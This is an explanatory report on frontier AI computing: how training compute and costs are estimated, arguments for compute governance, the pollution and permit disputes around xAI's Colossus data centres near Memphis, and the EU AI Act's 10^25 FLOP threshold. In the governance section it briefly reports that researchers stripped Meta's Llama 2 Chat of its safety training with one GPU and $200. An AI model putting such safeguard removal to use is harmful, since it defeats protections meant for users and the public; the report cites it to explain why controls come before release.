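# Responsible use of computing resources in frontier AI development

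## What a frontier training run consumes, and how computing can be governed

Companies such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, by running very large numbers of specialised chips for weeks or months. They spend billions of dollars a year on those chips and use as much electricity as a large city. Responsible use of computing resources means deciding well how much of this computing should happen, where, for whom and under what conditions. Researchers and officials call computing power "compute", and they use "compute governance" to mean rules about computing hardware and its use that steer how AI develops.

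### Chips, clusters and the stages of training

An AI chip is a processor that carries out many multiplications and additions at the same time. The best-known type is the graphics processing unit, or GPU, which engineers first designed to draw images on screens and AI researchers began using around 2010. Analysts compare and add up different chips by converting them into "H100-equivalents", based on Nvidia's H100. They count the work chips do in floating-point operations, or FLOP, each a single arithmetic step.

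One H100 would need roughly 8,000 years to complete a large training run, so developers use fast networks to connect tens of thousands of chips into a cluster that works on one job. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta used up to 16,000 H100s, each rated at 700 watts, to train the largest version of Llama 3. Meta's engineers also saved the state of every chip during the run so that they could resume it after a failure.

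A model consists of parameters, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. In pretraining, the first and usually the largest stage, the model receives text in small pieces called tokens and predicts each token from the ones before it. The training software adjusts the parameters slightly to make the correct token more likely. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes later, the model attempts tasks such as solving a mathematics problem or writing software. A grader scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Inference is running a trained model to produce output, for customers or for the developer's own staff.

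Developers use so many chips because language models improve predictably with more training compute. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al., 2020) reported that a model's loss, a number that is lower the better the model predicts text, is proportional to training compute raised to the power of about −0.054. Ten times the compute therefore lowers the loss by about 12 per cent. The gain is small, but it held steadily over a wide range, and better prediction has tended to bring better performance on practical tasks, if not always smoothly. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. In July 2026 the largest training run it knew of was xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP.

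### From parameters to electricity and money

Anyone who knows the size of a model and the amount of text it learned from can estimate its training compute with a short formula:

C = 6ND

C is the number of operations, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the 6 covers a forward and a backward pass. For each token, the chips do about two operations per parameter to make a prediction (one multiplication and one addition), then about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

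Many recent models have a "mixture-of-experts" design, in which each token passes through only some of the parameters. For these models, N counts only the active parameters. *UberWeb* (2026) lists Trinity Large with 400 billion parameters, of which 13 billion are active for each token. With 17 trillion training tokens, the formula gives 1.3×10^24 FLOP. Using the total parameter count by mistake would give a figure about thirty times as large.

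The data table *Compute-intensive models* estimates the training compute of Llama 3 by multiplying 6 by 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens. The result, 3.8×10^25 FLOP, matches the figure Meta reported.

Now take a hypothetical model somewhat larger than that, with 500 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, on a cluster of 100,000 H100s:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
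| Training compute | 6 × (5×10^11) × (3.3×10^13) | about 10^26 FLOP |
| Chip time | 10^26 ÷ (4×10^14 per second × 3,600 seconds) | about 69 million chip-hours |
| Duration | 69 million ÷ 100,000 chips | about 29 days |
| Electricity | 69 million × 1.5 kW | about 104 GWh |
| Rental cost | 69 million × $3 | about $208 million |

The first line is close to exact for a run of this kind. The lines below it depend on assumptions about the hardware. The rate of 4×10^14 useful operations a second comes from Meta's experience. The web page *Llama 3.1* reproduces figures from a conference talk by Pavan Balaji showing that each H100 achieved between 3.8 and 4.3×10^14. That is about 40 per cent of the chip's theoretical peak, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another.

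The assumed 1.5 kW per chip is roughly double the rating of the chip alone. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the power draw of Nvidia's eight-chip H100 server as 10.2 kW, or about 1.28 kW per chip before networking, storage and cooling. The 1.5 kW figure adds less than a fifth for those, so a badly cooled site would use more.

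The GPU rental price is the least stable of these numbers. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* put one-year H100 contracts at $1.70 an hour in October 2025 and $2.35 in March 2026. By August, the rental price had reached nearly $3, according to World Journal's *算力仍缺、Nvidia舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* reported that the cloud company Nebius had raised its on-demand rate to $4.50, effective October. The same run costs $163 million at $2.35 an hour and $312 million at $4.50. At an assumed ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the run's 104 GWh of electricity accounts for only about $10 million of this, so a developer has much more reason to keep its chips busy than to save power.

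Other assumptions lead to quite different totals. In *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark also estimated the cost of a 10^26 FLOP run on H100s and got $69 million. He assumed a price of $2 an hour and the use of 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles about twice as fast as the usual 16-bit ones. He then multiplied by 1.5 to account for bugs and cluster failures, which raised the estimate to $104 million. The number of operations is therefore a rough guide to how much money or energy a run uses, and two runs with the same number of operations can differ by a factor of two or three.

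### One run among many uses

Developing a model takes a lot of computing that the formula does not cover. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared what three companies spent on research and development compute with the estimated cost of the runs that produced their released models. OpenAI spent about $5 billion in 2024, of which 9.6 per cent went on final runs. At the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to disclose their spending when they went public, the shares were 22.6 and 12.3 per cent. The rest went on smaller experiments, generating synthetic training data, and models that the companies never released.

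These figures are shares of spending. Experiments involve idle chips and failed jobs, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed. Three companies are also a small sample, and Denain and Wu give wide error margins for each. Even so, these caveats are unlikely to explain a four- to tenfold difference between the named run and the whole effort.

In RL training, the model has to generate attempts before they can be scored, and generating text uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume a markedly lower rate of useful work for it. A given number of operations in RL training therefore takes more chip-hours and electricity than the table suggests.

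Among the customers, OpenAI had access to about 1.7 million H100-equivalents drawing 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Over that year, it split its compute roughly evenly between research and inference. Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models and $2.7 billion on inference in 2025. The example run is modest by comparison. Its 100,000 chips draw 150 MW, about as much as 120,000 American homes, but a fleet drawing 1.9 GW uses the run's entire 104 GWh in 55 hours.

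The largest training run can shrink even as developers build more computing capacity. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5, although data centre construction continued. A regulator who tracked only the size of final training runs would have seen a decline.

### Why compute offers a point of control

Rules for AI could target the data, algorithms, people or compute that go into a model. Sastry and colleagues, from universities, research institutes and OpenAI, argue that compute is the most practical target. Their first reason is its importance to AI development. Over thirteen years, developers increased the training compute of notable AI systems by a factor of 350 million. Cheaper chips explain only part of that increase, because operations per dollar doubled about every two years while training compute doubled every six months. Most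 of the growth came from companies buying more chips, and a company that wants to stay at the frontier has to keep buying more.

The other half of the argument is that governments can get hold of compute, thanks to four properties.

Computing on this scale is hard to hide, because a data centre for frontier training can cover several football fields, needs cooling plant and a grid connection, and may cost billions of dollars. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that someone could conceal a site underground or inside another industrial plant, and that finding a data centre does not reveal what is running in it. The operator can learn a little more from network traffic. In *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, a summary of that work, Heim, Anderljung and two other co-authors point out that clusters serving customers carry constant internet traffic, whereas clusters in training mostly read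 data stored on site.

Computing power is excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it, by unplugging it if necessary. A chip that is busy with one job also cannot do another. Data and algorithms, by contrast, can spread easily once someone has published them. In the 1970s, for example, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

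Compute is quantifiable in that inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, memory and network bandwidth. This claim needs more qualification than the others, because a chip count sets an upper limit on what a site can compute but does not show how many operations went into a particular model. Outsiders depend largely on the developer's own records for that figure. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that methods of measuring training compute "are not yet fully standardized". *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) goes further, arguing that policies built on hardware or compute controls assume these controls are technically feasible without demonstrating it.

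Few companies make the chips used in frontier training. In 2020 the Taiwanese firm TSMC had about 90 per cent of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only ASML, in the Netherlands, produces. Nvidia had more than 90 per cent of the market for data-centre GPUs, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google dominate chip rental outside China. A government that can influence these few firms can influence most of the world's frontier computing, though this would change if rivals built their own supply chain.

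Sastry and colleagues see three uses for these properties. The first is visibility into who is developing what. Governments can require developers to report large training runs, or require cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks on whoever rents their chips. The second is allocation, which means influencing who gets compute, for instance by buying it for researchers who could not otherwise afford it. A bolder version would have a government hold a large reserve of chips and release or withhold them to change the pace of AI progress.

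Cloud providers can enforce rules by cutting off customers who break them. Manufacturers could also build chips that connect at high speed to only a small number of others, which would make them useless for a large cluster. Or they could build chips that start a very large run only after several parties have approved it with cryptographic signatures. The authors call enforcement through the hardware "highly speculative", and they do not all agree that it would be desirable.

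Most industries face rules on the finished product, but Sastry and colleagues give a reason to intervene before an AI model exists, which is that control gets much harder afterwards. A developer needs a huge cluster to train a frontier model, but anyone who obtains a copy can run it on far less. Changing the copy can be even cheaper. The paper cites researchers who removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat with one GPU and $200.

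### What could go wrong

The same authors discuss the dangers of their own proposal at length. Reports on computing could expose personal data and trade secrets, and a central store of them would attract spies. Officials might abuse their control over chips, or large companies might capture that control to keep out competitors. Heim and colleagues also caution that several of the paper's authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious interest in the rules, and they call suspicion for that reason "healthy".

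Sastry and colleagues would limit these harms by leaving small-scale and consumer computing alone. They estimate that high-end AI chips for data centres made up fewer than one in 400,000 chips produced in 2022, so rules for those chips need not affect ordinary users. They also want legal safeguards such as judicial review, and would impose controls in advance only where the possible harm is too large for anyone to compensate for later.

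Compute also becomes a less precise guide to capability over time, because researchers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with fewer operations. *Beyond Training* (2026), drawing on earlier work by Ansari, estimates that the number needed falls by roughly a factor of three a year on the most demanding benchmarks. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take about 10^25 in a little over two years, and a legal threshold fixed in operations would correspond to a different level of capability. Developers can also improve results by running a finished model for longer on each question, which a count of training compute leaves out. Compute is already an imprecise guide for small specialised models. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes better than human experts, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train.

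How much this matters depends on whether the worry is about a fixed level of capability or about the lead held by the most advanced models. If a certain level is dangerous, for example because a model at that level could help someone make a biological weapon, then falling costs will put it within reach of more and more people, and control over large clusters only delays this. The delay may still be worthwhile, but only if someone uses it to prepare defences. If the main danger comes from the new capabilities of the most advanced models, controlling compute remains useful for as long as those models need the largest clusters. Sastry and colleagues lean towards the second view for general-purpose models, and propose that regulators review their thresholds at least once a year.

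### Three questions about responsible use

People who call for responsible use of compute may have different complaints, and evidence that settles one is often irrelevant to another.

One question is how a data centre affects its neighbours and the electricity grid. These effects depend on how much power and water it uses and how much exhaust it emits, and hardly at all on what the computing is for. The 150 MW in the example puts the same load on a local grid whether the chips are training a model or answering customers. Compute governance as Sastry and colleagues describe it barely deals with these effects; they mention only that better reporting of usage would help in judging environmental impact.

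Access to compute raises separate questions of fairness and safety. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, while a university group could not afford a single $208 million training run. This gap is an argument for spreading chips more widely, but governments that fear their use by rival militaries or criminals want to restrict them. Either policy requires someone to know who is using the chips and to decide who should get them.

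The remaining questions are whether the model being trained is dangerous and what its developer should have to show before a large run starts or continues. A run could use clean power, compensate every neighbour and still produce a model that helps people break into computer networks. The number of operations used in training is a proxy for the model's capability, but tests of the model itself may eventually be a better measure.

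The aims can also conflict. Requiring a licence for large training runs might make dangerous models easier to supervise, but if only the richest companies could meet its conditions, it would reduce everyone else's access.

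## xAI's Colossus data centres: electricity, air and water

Colossus is a group of data centres in and around Memphis, Tennessee, where Elon Musk's company xAI trains and runs its chatbot, Grok. Musk's rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, so the owner also appears in recent documents as SpaceXAI or SpaceX. The second site, Colossus 2, ranked first in Epoch AI's September 2026 list of operating AI data centres, with about 946 MW of power capacity. xAI reached that size quickly by assembling its own gas-fired power plant next to a residential neighbourhood, without air permits for its turbines.

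### From South Memphis to Southaven

Memphis's chamber of commerce announced xAI's first site in June 2024, to general surprise. xAI moved into an industrial park in south Memphis and was soon running gas turbines there. According to The Independent's *NAACP files intent to sue Elon Musk's xAI company*, xAI started the turbines without applying for a permit, under an exemption that lasted 364 days. It later applied to the Shelby County Health Department for a permit for 15 turbines, but the Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit legal group, counted as many as 35.

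xAI said it would fit the turbines with equipment to reduce emissions, and pointed to the billions of dollars it was investing, the millions it paid in local taxes and the hundreds of jobs it was creating. The law center replied that people living nearby already faced cancer risks at four times the national average. Its lawyers hoped the health department would step in, but one of them said this never happened, in Floodlight's *Thermal Drone Footage Shows Musk’s AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*. xAI later removed 20 turbines and obtained permits for the other 15, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Tried to Shut Down Pollution Lawsuit* recounts.

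The company did much the same thing on a larger scale at Colossus 2, in Memphis's Whitehaven neighbourhood, but put most of the turbines about a mile away, across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Gaffney explains in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus* that the grid could not deliver enough electricity on xAI's schedule, and that waiting would have been expensive. Gaffney cites an estimate by Cleanview, an energy-data firm, that AI data centres can earn $10 million to $12 million a year per megawatt. At that rate, 946 MW would earn $26 million to $31 million a day.

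The first turbines reached Southaven in August 2025, and xAI acknowledged 27 the following January. In July 2026, Reuters' *Pollution from Musk’s unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* reported 59, based on emails between the company's consultants and the state regulator. State records soon listed 69, with a combined capacity of 1,771 MW. Gauld, Varon and colleagues' *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) reports that only 14 of the 69 had selective catalytic reduction (SCR), which removes most of the nitrogen oxides by passing the exhaust over a catalyst.

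The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) approved a permanent 1.2 GW plant with 41 turbines in March 2026, three weeks after the state's only public hearing on it. Construction fell behind, so xAI kept using the temporary turbines. Engadget's *SpaceXAI says it will take a year* (2026) reported that xAI had agreed with MDEQ to start removing them in August 2026 and finish by July 2027. Trailer-mounted turbines can normally run for up to 12 months in Mississippi, but MDEQ let some of these run for another five months, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026).

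Colossus 2 also gained a new grid connection in late November 2026 from the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility. Musk said the link would provide "almost a gigawatt" of additional power, but TVA did not confirm the figure, according to Skidmore's *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX’s 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center* (2026). *SpaceX Colossus 2* (Voltgrid News, 2026) reports that TVA's last documented approval was for more than 100 MW.

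### The dispute over permits

The Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, requires a permit for any stationary plant that could emit more than 100 short tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides. Getting a permit involves a technical review and a public comment period, and can take years. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (Qiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the permit for xAI's permanent plant requires SCR on every turbine and continuous monitoring of nitrogen oxides, while the temporary fleet next to it is subject to neither requirement.

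MDEQ told xAI in 2025 that it needed no permit because the turbines sat on flatbed trailers, which made them "mobile" and "temporary". The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) disagreed in January 2026, writing that exempting such machines could leave them with no emission standards. Nearly two weeks later, Floodlight flew a drone with a thermal camera over Southaven and found more than a dozen unpermitted turbines still running. The EPA did not act against xAI and has since told Reuters that it is considering "regulatory flexibilities" for portable units.

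The NAACP, a national civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech on 14 April 2026 under the Clean Air Act's citizen-suit provision, which lets private parties take polluters to court. The Justice Department joined the case in June to get it dismissed. It argued that only the federal government could decide whether to pursue such cases, and that restricting the turbines would threaten national security. In support, a Pentagon official declared that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national-security work.

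Judge Debra Brown rejected the department's request on 19 October. According to Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*, she held that Congress meant to let individuals sue even when governments decline to enforce the law, and that the security concerns were not relevant to the case. The military's reliance on Grok may be a good reason to keep the data centre running, but it does not explain why 55 of the 69 turbines had to run without catalytic controls.

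Eleven days later, Brown denied xAI's own motion to dismiss. She found that turbines of this size, which do not propel themselves and are not meant to move while operating, are not mobile sources under Mississippi's federally approved air-quality plan. The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive* reports that she also rejected xAI's claims that the NAACP lacked standing and that citizen suits are unconstitutional. The opinion removes xAI's main defence, but the court has not yet ruled on whether the company broke the law or on the NAACP's request for an injunction.

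MDEQ replied that it is not a party to the case and that the order does not bind it. It told reporters it would make sure its policies comply with the law once the litigation ends. Appeals could delay that. The law firm Arnold & Porter expected them because the two rulings affect data-centre litigation and citizen suits well beyond Memphis (*Court Rejects Government's Power To Dismiss Citizen Suits*, 2026). By 30 November the federal government had asked the court for permission to appeal (Setty, *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, 2026).

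Opponents have had less success against the permanent plant. The state permit board heard their challenge on 9 and 10 November and upheld the permit for all 41 turbines (Ireland, 2026, *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven*). The regulator had "ruled in favor of itself", according to *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* in the local newspaper, The Daily Memphian.

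Neighbours have also filed a proposed class action about noise. Gaffney says a $7 million sound wall does little to muffle the plant, and compares the noise to a plane taking off and never leaving. One resident in his twenties told Reuters that the noise wakes him at night and that he can do nothing about it because Musk has more money. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Say Power Plant Noise Suit Claims Are 'Flawed'* reports that xAI and SpaceX have asked the court to throw out several of the claims, which they say rest on "flawed legal theories".

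### Measuring the exhaust

Gas turbines emit nitrogen oxides, which irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. Nobody continuously measures the exhaust of the temporary turbines, so researchers have had to estimate the emissions from outside.

Gauld and colleagues, at MIT and the non-profit Carbon Mapper, used TEMPO, a NASA satellite instrument that maps nitrogen dioxide over North America every daylight hour. Because a single image is too noisy to show the plume clearly, they rotated each image to a common wind direction, averaged the images over two weeks and subtracted the pollution from before the turbines arrived. Multiplying the amount of gas along a line across the plume, downwind of the turbines, by the wind speed gives an emission rate.

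To check the method, they applied it to seven power plants that have monitors in their stacks. The satellite estimates came out too low by a factor of 1.78 on average, so they scaled up the Southaven result accordingly:

489 kg an hour × 1.78 = 870 kg an hour

Qiang and colleagues, at two Hong Kong universities, confirmed the increase with two satellites but calculated the emissions from the ground up. They multiplied each turbine's estimated output by an emission rate for its model. The result was only a quarter of the MIT figure:

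| Source | Method | What it covers | Nitrogen oxides, kg an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauld and colleagues | Satellite, corrected against stack monitors | Whole fleet, after February 2026 | 870 ± 165 |
| Qiang and colleagues | Turbine list and emission rates | Whole fleet, April to July 2026 | 216 |
| Qiang and colleagues | Scheduled gas deliveries and stack tests | Whole fleet, mid-July to September 2026 | 181 to 309 |
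| Reuters | Manufacturers' data, constant 80% load | 30 turbines, potential emissions | about 260 |
| NAACP | Legal claim of potential emissions | The Southaven plant | over 500 |
| MDEQ permit | Legal limit | The 41 permanent turbines | 47 |

The uncorrected satellite estimate of 489 kg is already more than double the inventory, so the correction factor does not explain the gap. Gauld and colleagues' result implies at least 0.93 grams per kilowatt-hour for turbines without SCR, even if they ran at full power all the time. Stack tests of two similar turbines at another site found 0.36 and 0.38 grams. The Southaven units could be emitting much more than the tested ones, which an inventory based on standard rates would miss. The satellite method could also be less accurate over a city than over the isolated plants that the MIT team used for calibration. Gas deliveries support the lower figure,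 but they only limit how much fuel the plant burned. The figure for emissions per unit of fuel still comes from tests elsewhere, and monitors in the Southaven stacks would resolve the disagreement.

Gauld and colleagues describe their estimate as about 19 times what they would expect under the March 2026 permit. The lower estimate is still nearly five times that expected level. The permit covers the permanent turbines, so these ratios show how much cleaner a plant with full controls would be, not whether the temporary fleet breached its own limits.

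The two teams agree much more closely on air pollution. Both found that nitrogen dioxide near the plant rose by about half. Qiang and colleagues compared this increase with changes at 655 other urban locations in the United States and found none as unusual in any year since 2020. The increase extended downwind and grew as xAI added turbines, and the two TVA gas plants nearby could not account for it.

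About 116,000 people live in the area where the increase was largest. About 76 per cent are Black, and 27 per cent live below the federal poverty line. Two-thirds live in Tennessee, so they had no say in Mississippi's permit process. Reuters found that estimated asthma rates were already above the county figure in 27 of the 28 census tracts within five miles.

Using an air-quality model, Qiang and colleagues then estimated that the fleet causes about 4.4 premature deaths a year, 82 per cent of them outside Mississippi. The model calculates how nitrogen oxides form fine particles and where the wind carries them, then applies the death rates that earlier health studies associate with those particles. Using death rates from a more recent study raises the estimate to 8.5. Both figures are based on the low estimate of emissions and leave out ozone, childhood asthma and the particles that turbines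 emit directly, so they are more likely to be too low than too high.

xAI says its data show that local air quality "continues to meet or exceed EPA standards". This may be true, since pollution can rise by half and stay within a legal limit. But the nearest regulatory nitrogen dioxide monitor is 25 km away, outside the affected area, and had reported no data for 2026 by May. Satellites measure the gas in a whole column of air, which is not the same as the concentration people breathe at ground level. The official monitoring network can therefore neither confirm nor refute the company's claim.

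### Water for cooling and water off the site

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, and many data centres remove that heat by evaporating water. A site that drew a constant 946 MW and evaporated one litre per kilowatt-hour would use about 23 million litres a day. A site that circulated its cooling water in closed pipes and blew the heat into the air would use far less water, but more electricity for fans and chillers.

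The Independent reported that xAI was spending $80 million on a water recycling plant to support the Memphis utility. Recycled water can replace some of the drinking water used for cooling, but the $80 million figure does not measure how much water the data centres draw or how much of it the plant would replace.

Mississippi's complaint about water is over construction. Rain can wash debris and chemicals off a construction site into streams, so state law requires a permit before work starts. MDEQ inspectors visited Southaven in July 2026 and confirmed that xAI had begun building on about 30 acres without a permit, according to La Nación's *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges*. At one property next to a creek, they found that the company had done nothing to protect storm drains.

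MDEQ said it would seek the maximum penalty of $25,000 a day for each of two violations. The company has told investors that it could owe up to $6.1 million and is negotiating a settlement. If Cleanview's revenue estimate is roughly right, a fine of $25,000 is about a thousandth of what a data centre the size of Colossus 2 can earn in a day. A fine that size would hardly deter a company that thought waiting for a permit would delay it by even a week.

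### Capacity, draw and consumption

News reports give Colossus's size in megawatts, but the number may refer to the chips, the whole building, the turbines or the grid connection. These figures can differ by a factor of two or more.

Gauld and colleagues cite an estimate of roughly 770,000 GPUs at Colossus 2 in July 2026, with a computing demand of nearly 1 GW. Dividing Epoch AI's 946 MW by that number of GPUs gives about 1.2 kW per chip, including a share of the other computing equipment. Cooling and electrical losses add to the computing load. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) measures this overhead as the site's total power draw divided by that of its computing equipment. With a PUE of 1.2, 946 MW of computing would require 1,135 MW in total. If the 946 MW already included this overhead, only 788 MW would be left for computing.

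A data centre also rarely draws its full capacity, because some chips are idle, under repair or waiting for work. This kind of utilisation is different from the 40 per cent of theoretical speed that Meta's chips achieved, since a chip waiting for data still uses a good deal of power. Annual consumption is therefore:

energy = capacity × average share of capacity in use × 8,760 hours

The site would use about 8.3 TWh a year if it ran constantly at its full capacity of 946 MW. That is 1.7 per cent of the about 485 TWh that data centres worldwide used in 2025. At an average of 80 per cent of capacity, it would use 6.6 TWh, or 1.4 per cent.

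The turbines' capacity is a poor guide to electricity consumption. In Qiang and colleagues' inventory, units without SCR emitted 98 per cent of the 216 kg an hour, at 0.46 kg per megawatt-hour, which implies an average output of about 460 MW. Since those units generated 78 per cent of the electricity, the whole fleet averaged about 590 MW between April and July 2026, while its installed capacity grew from 1.0 to about 1.8 GW. On average, xAI was therefore using less than half of the installed capacity, which is unsurprising for a plant that needs spare turbines and was still growing.

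Gaffney writes that the July capacity could supply more than 1.4 million homes. That figure is correct if every turbine runs at full power, but 590 MW would supply fewer than half a million homes.

### Who pays for the power

Connecting a large data centre to the grid requires a substation and a power line, often stronger transmission elsewhere, and enough power stations to meet the new demand. American utilities usually recover these costs from all their customers over decades, unless a rule or contract requires the customer who caused them to pay. Households and other businesses may therefore have to pay for equipment that serves a single company, and they bear the loss if that company leaves or never arrives.

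xAI has paid for some of this itself, including $35 million for a substation at the first Memphis site. By generating its own electricity in Southaven, it also kept the cost of the turbines off other people's bills. TVA says that the new connection, with large batteries on site, will keep the grid reliable and power affordable. It is hard to judge that claim without knowing the size of the connection. A supply of 100 MW is routine for a large utility, while a full gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor, and someone would have to pay to build or reserve that much.

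The emissions also harm the neighbours' health. Qiang and colleagues value the deaths in their main estimate at $49 million a year, or about one cent per kilowatt-hour at an average output of 590 MW. If the true emissions are four times as high, as the MIT measurement suggests, it would be closer to four cents.

Catalytic controls (SCR) would prevent most of this damage. Qiang and colleagues calculate that over 30 years, SCR on a new turbine prevents damage worth about one and a half times its cost. Over a single temporary stay, or counting only the damage inside Mississippi, the benefits are smaller than the cost. But a turbine keeps polluting after it moves, and the company leasing out this fleet depreciates its machines over 25 years. Qiang and colleagues therefore propose emission standards that follow a turbine from site to site. This seems better than counting a turbine's time anew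 at each site, though it would need federal or multi-state enforcement.

Texas has tried to deal with the costs before connecting more data centres. Governor Greg Abbott effectively suspended new data-centre connections in August 2026 and halted emission permits for such projects in September, according to UA.News' *SpaceX likely gets first Texas data center permit*. Large customers had asked the state's grid operator, ERCOT, for 474 GW, more than five times its record demand. The chairman of the state's utility commission said much of this might never materialise. If ERCOT built for all of it, other customers could have to cover the cost.

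Texas's Senate Bill 6 requires applicants for a grid connection to prove that they control their site, pay most of the cost of grid upgrades, and accept disconnection in an emergency. The first condition discourages speculative requests and the second protects other customers from higher bills. Neither helps much when a developer avoids the grid. Chevron, for example, has agreed to supply Microsoft from a 2.67 GW gas plant in Texas that will not connect to ERCOT's network. Abbott's pause on emission permits was broader in this respect, because off-grid gas plants still need those permits.

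After the short pause, the state's environmental regulator returned to normal reviews on 16 November, although ERCOT's reports on the effects of data centres were not due until 10 December. The first project to get a permit afterwards was probably a $24 billion SpaceX data centre.

### Efficiency, training and inference

More efficient chips and software reduce the electricity needed for a given task, but total consumption also depends on the number of tasks. If the electricity per task halves while the number of tasks triples, consumption rises by 50 per cent. AI developers have so far used efficiency gains mainly to do more. For example, the compute used in frontier training runs has grown faster than better methods have cut the operations needed for a given level of performance.

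Colossus 2 is following the same pattern. Skidmore expects the TVA connection to support two more buildings, which would raise the site's capacity from 1.2 to 1.7 GW. IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* reports that SpaceX's filings describe the gas plant as the main source of power, with a growing supply from the grid. A company that is short of electricity and can earn millions of dollars from each extra megawatt has a strong incentive to use any power that efficient chips save to run more chips. Efficiency would reduce total electricity use only if demand stopped growing or someone capped the supply. Forecasters do not expect demand to stop growing soon. Qiang and colleagues cite projections that data centres will use 9.5 to 15.3 per cent of American electricity by 2030, up from 4.7 per cent in 2024.

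Local air pollution can fall even as electricity use rises. If the 41 permanent turbines meet their limits, they will emit far less nitrogen oxide than the fleet they replace. Replacing turbines that lack selective catalytic reduction (SCR) with grid electricity would also cut nitrogen oxide emissions, because the additional grid generation in this region emits about 0.18 kg per megawatt-hour, compared with 0.46 kg from those turbines. SCR does not remove carbon dioxide, however.

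Final training runs account for a small part of the total electricity, but in the OpenAI and Anthropic figures for 2025, research and training as a whole are at least roughly level with inference. This weakens another reply to critics of large training runs, which is that they should focus on inference because training uses little electricity by comparison. Colossus 2 may be weighted even more towards training, since Musk says its extra power will go towards training more advanced versions of Grok. But SpaceX has also agreed to provide data-centre capacity to Anthropic and Google, and their use of it could change the balance.

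The distinction between training and inference is most useful to grid operators. A developer can pause a training run during a power shortage and resume it from saved data, or run it in a region with spare power. A chatbot has to answer while customers wait, so a training site can more easily accept a condition such as Texas's emergency disconnection.

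## The European Union's threshold of 10^25 operations

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, imposes extra safety duties on companies based on how much computing they use to train a model. If a company trains a general-purpose AI model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The company must then test the model, reduce its risks, keep it secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

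At the speeds and prices of the earlier example run, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100 chip-hours and costs about $21 million. A cluster of 100,000 chips would finish in just under three days. Meta used nearly four times as much compute to train the largest version of Llama 3, and xAI used about fifty times as much for Grok 4. American reporting rules start at 10^26 FLOP.

### Which models the Act covers

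The Act defines a general-purpose model as one that can competently perform a wide range of tasks, which is hard to measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) offer a simpler test. A model normally qualifies if its developer used more than 10^23 FLOP to train it and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. One exception is a model trained with 10^24 FLOP purely to transcribe speech, which meets both conditions but can do only one thing.

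The guidelines show how the Commission intends to enforce the Act. They do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The 10^25 FLOP threshold is in the Act itself. The legal test for systemic risk is whether a model has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Passing the threshold only creates a presumption that a model has them.

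These rules apply to any company, wherever it is based, that places a general-purpose model on the EU market, for example by selling access, building the model into an app or offering it for download. The definition excludes models used for research before release. Internal use can count as placing a model on the market, but only if it is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. A company that trained a very large model and kept it for its own experiments might therefore have no obligations under the rules, even though the training would use as many chips as training a model for a product.

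### What counts towards the total

The Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training, and the Commission interprets this broadly. As a general rule, providers should count all the compute that contributes to the model's capabilities:

| Use of compute | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining, RL training and other fine-tuning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic training data | Yes |
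| Training other models whose parameters go into this one | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | No |
| Training the larger model from which this one learns (distillation) | No |
| Training a separate model to score attempts in RL | No |

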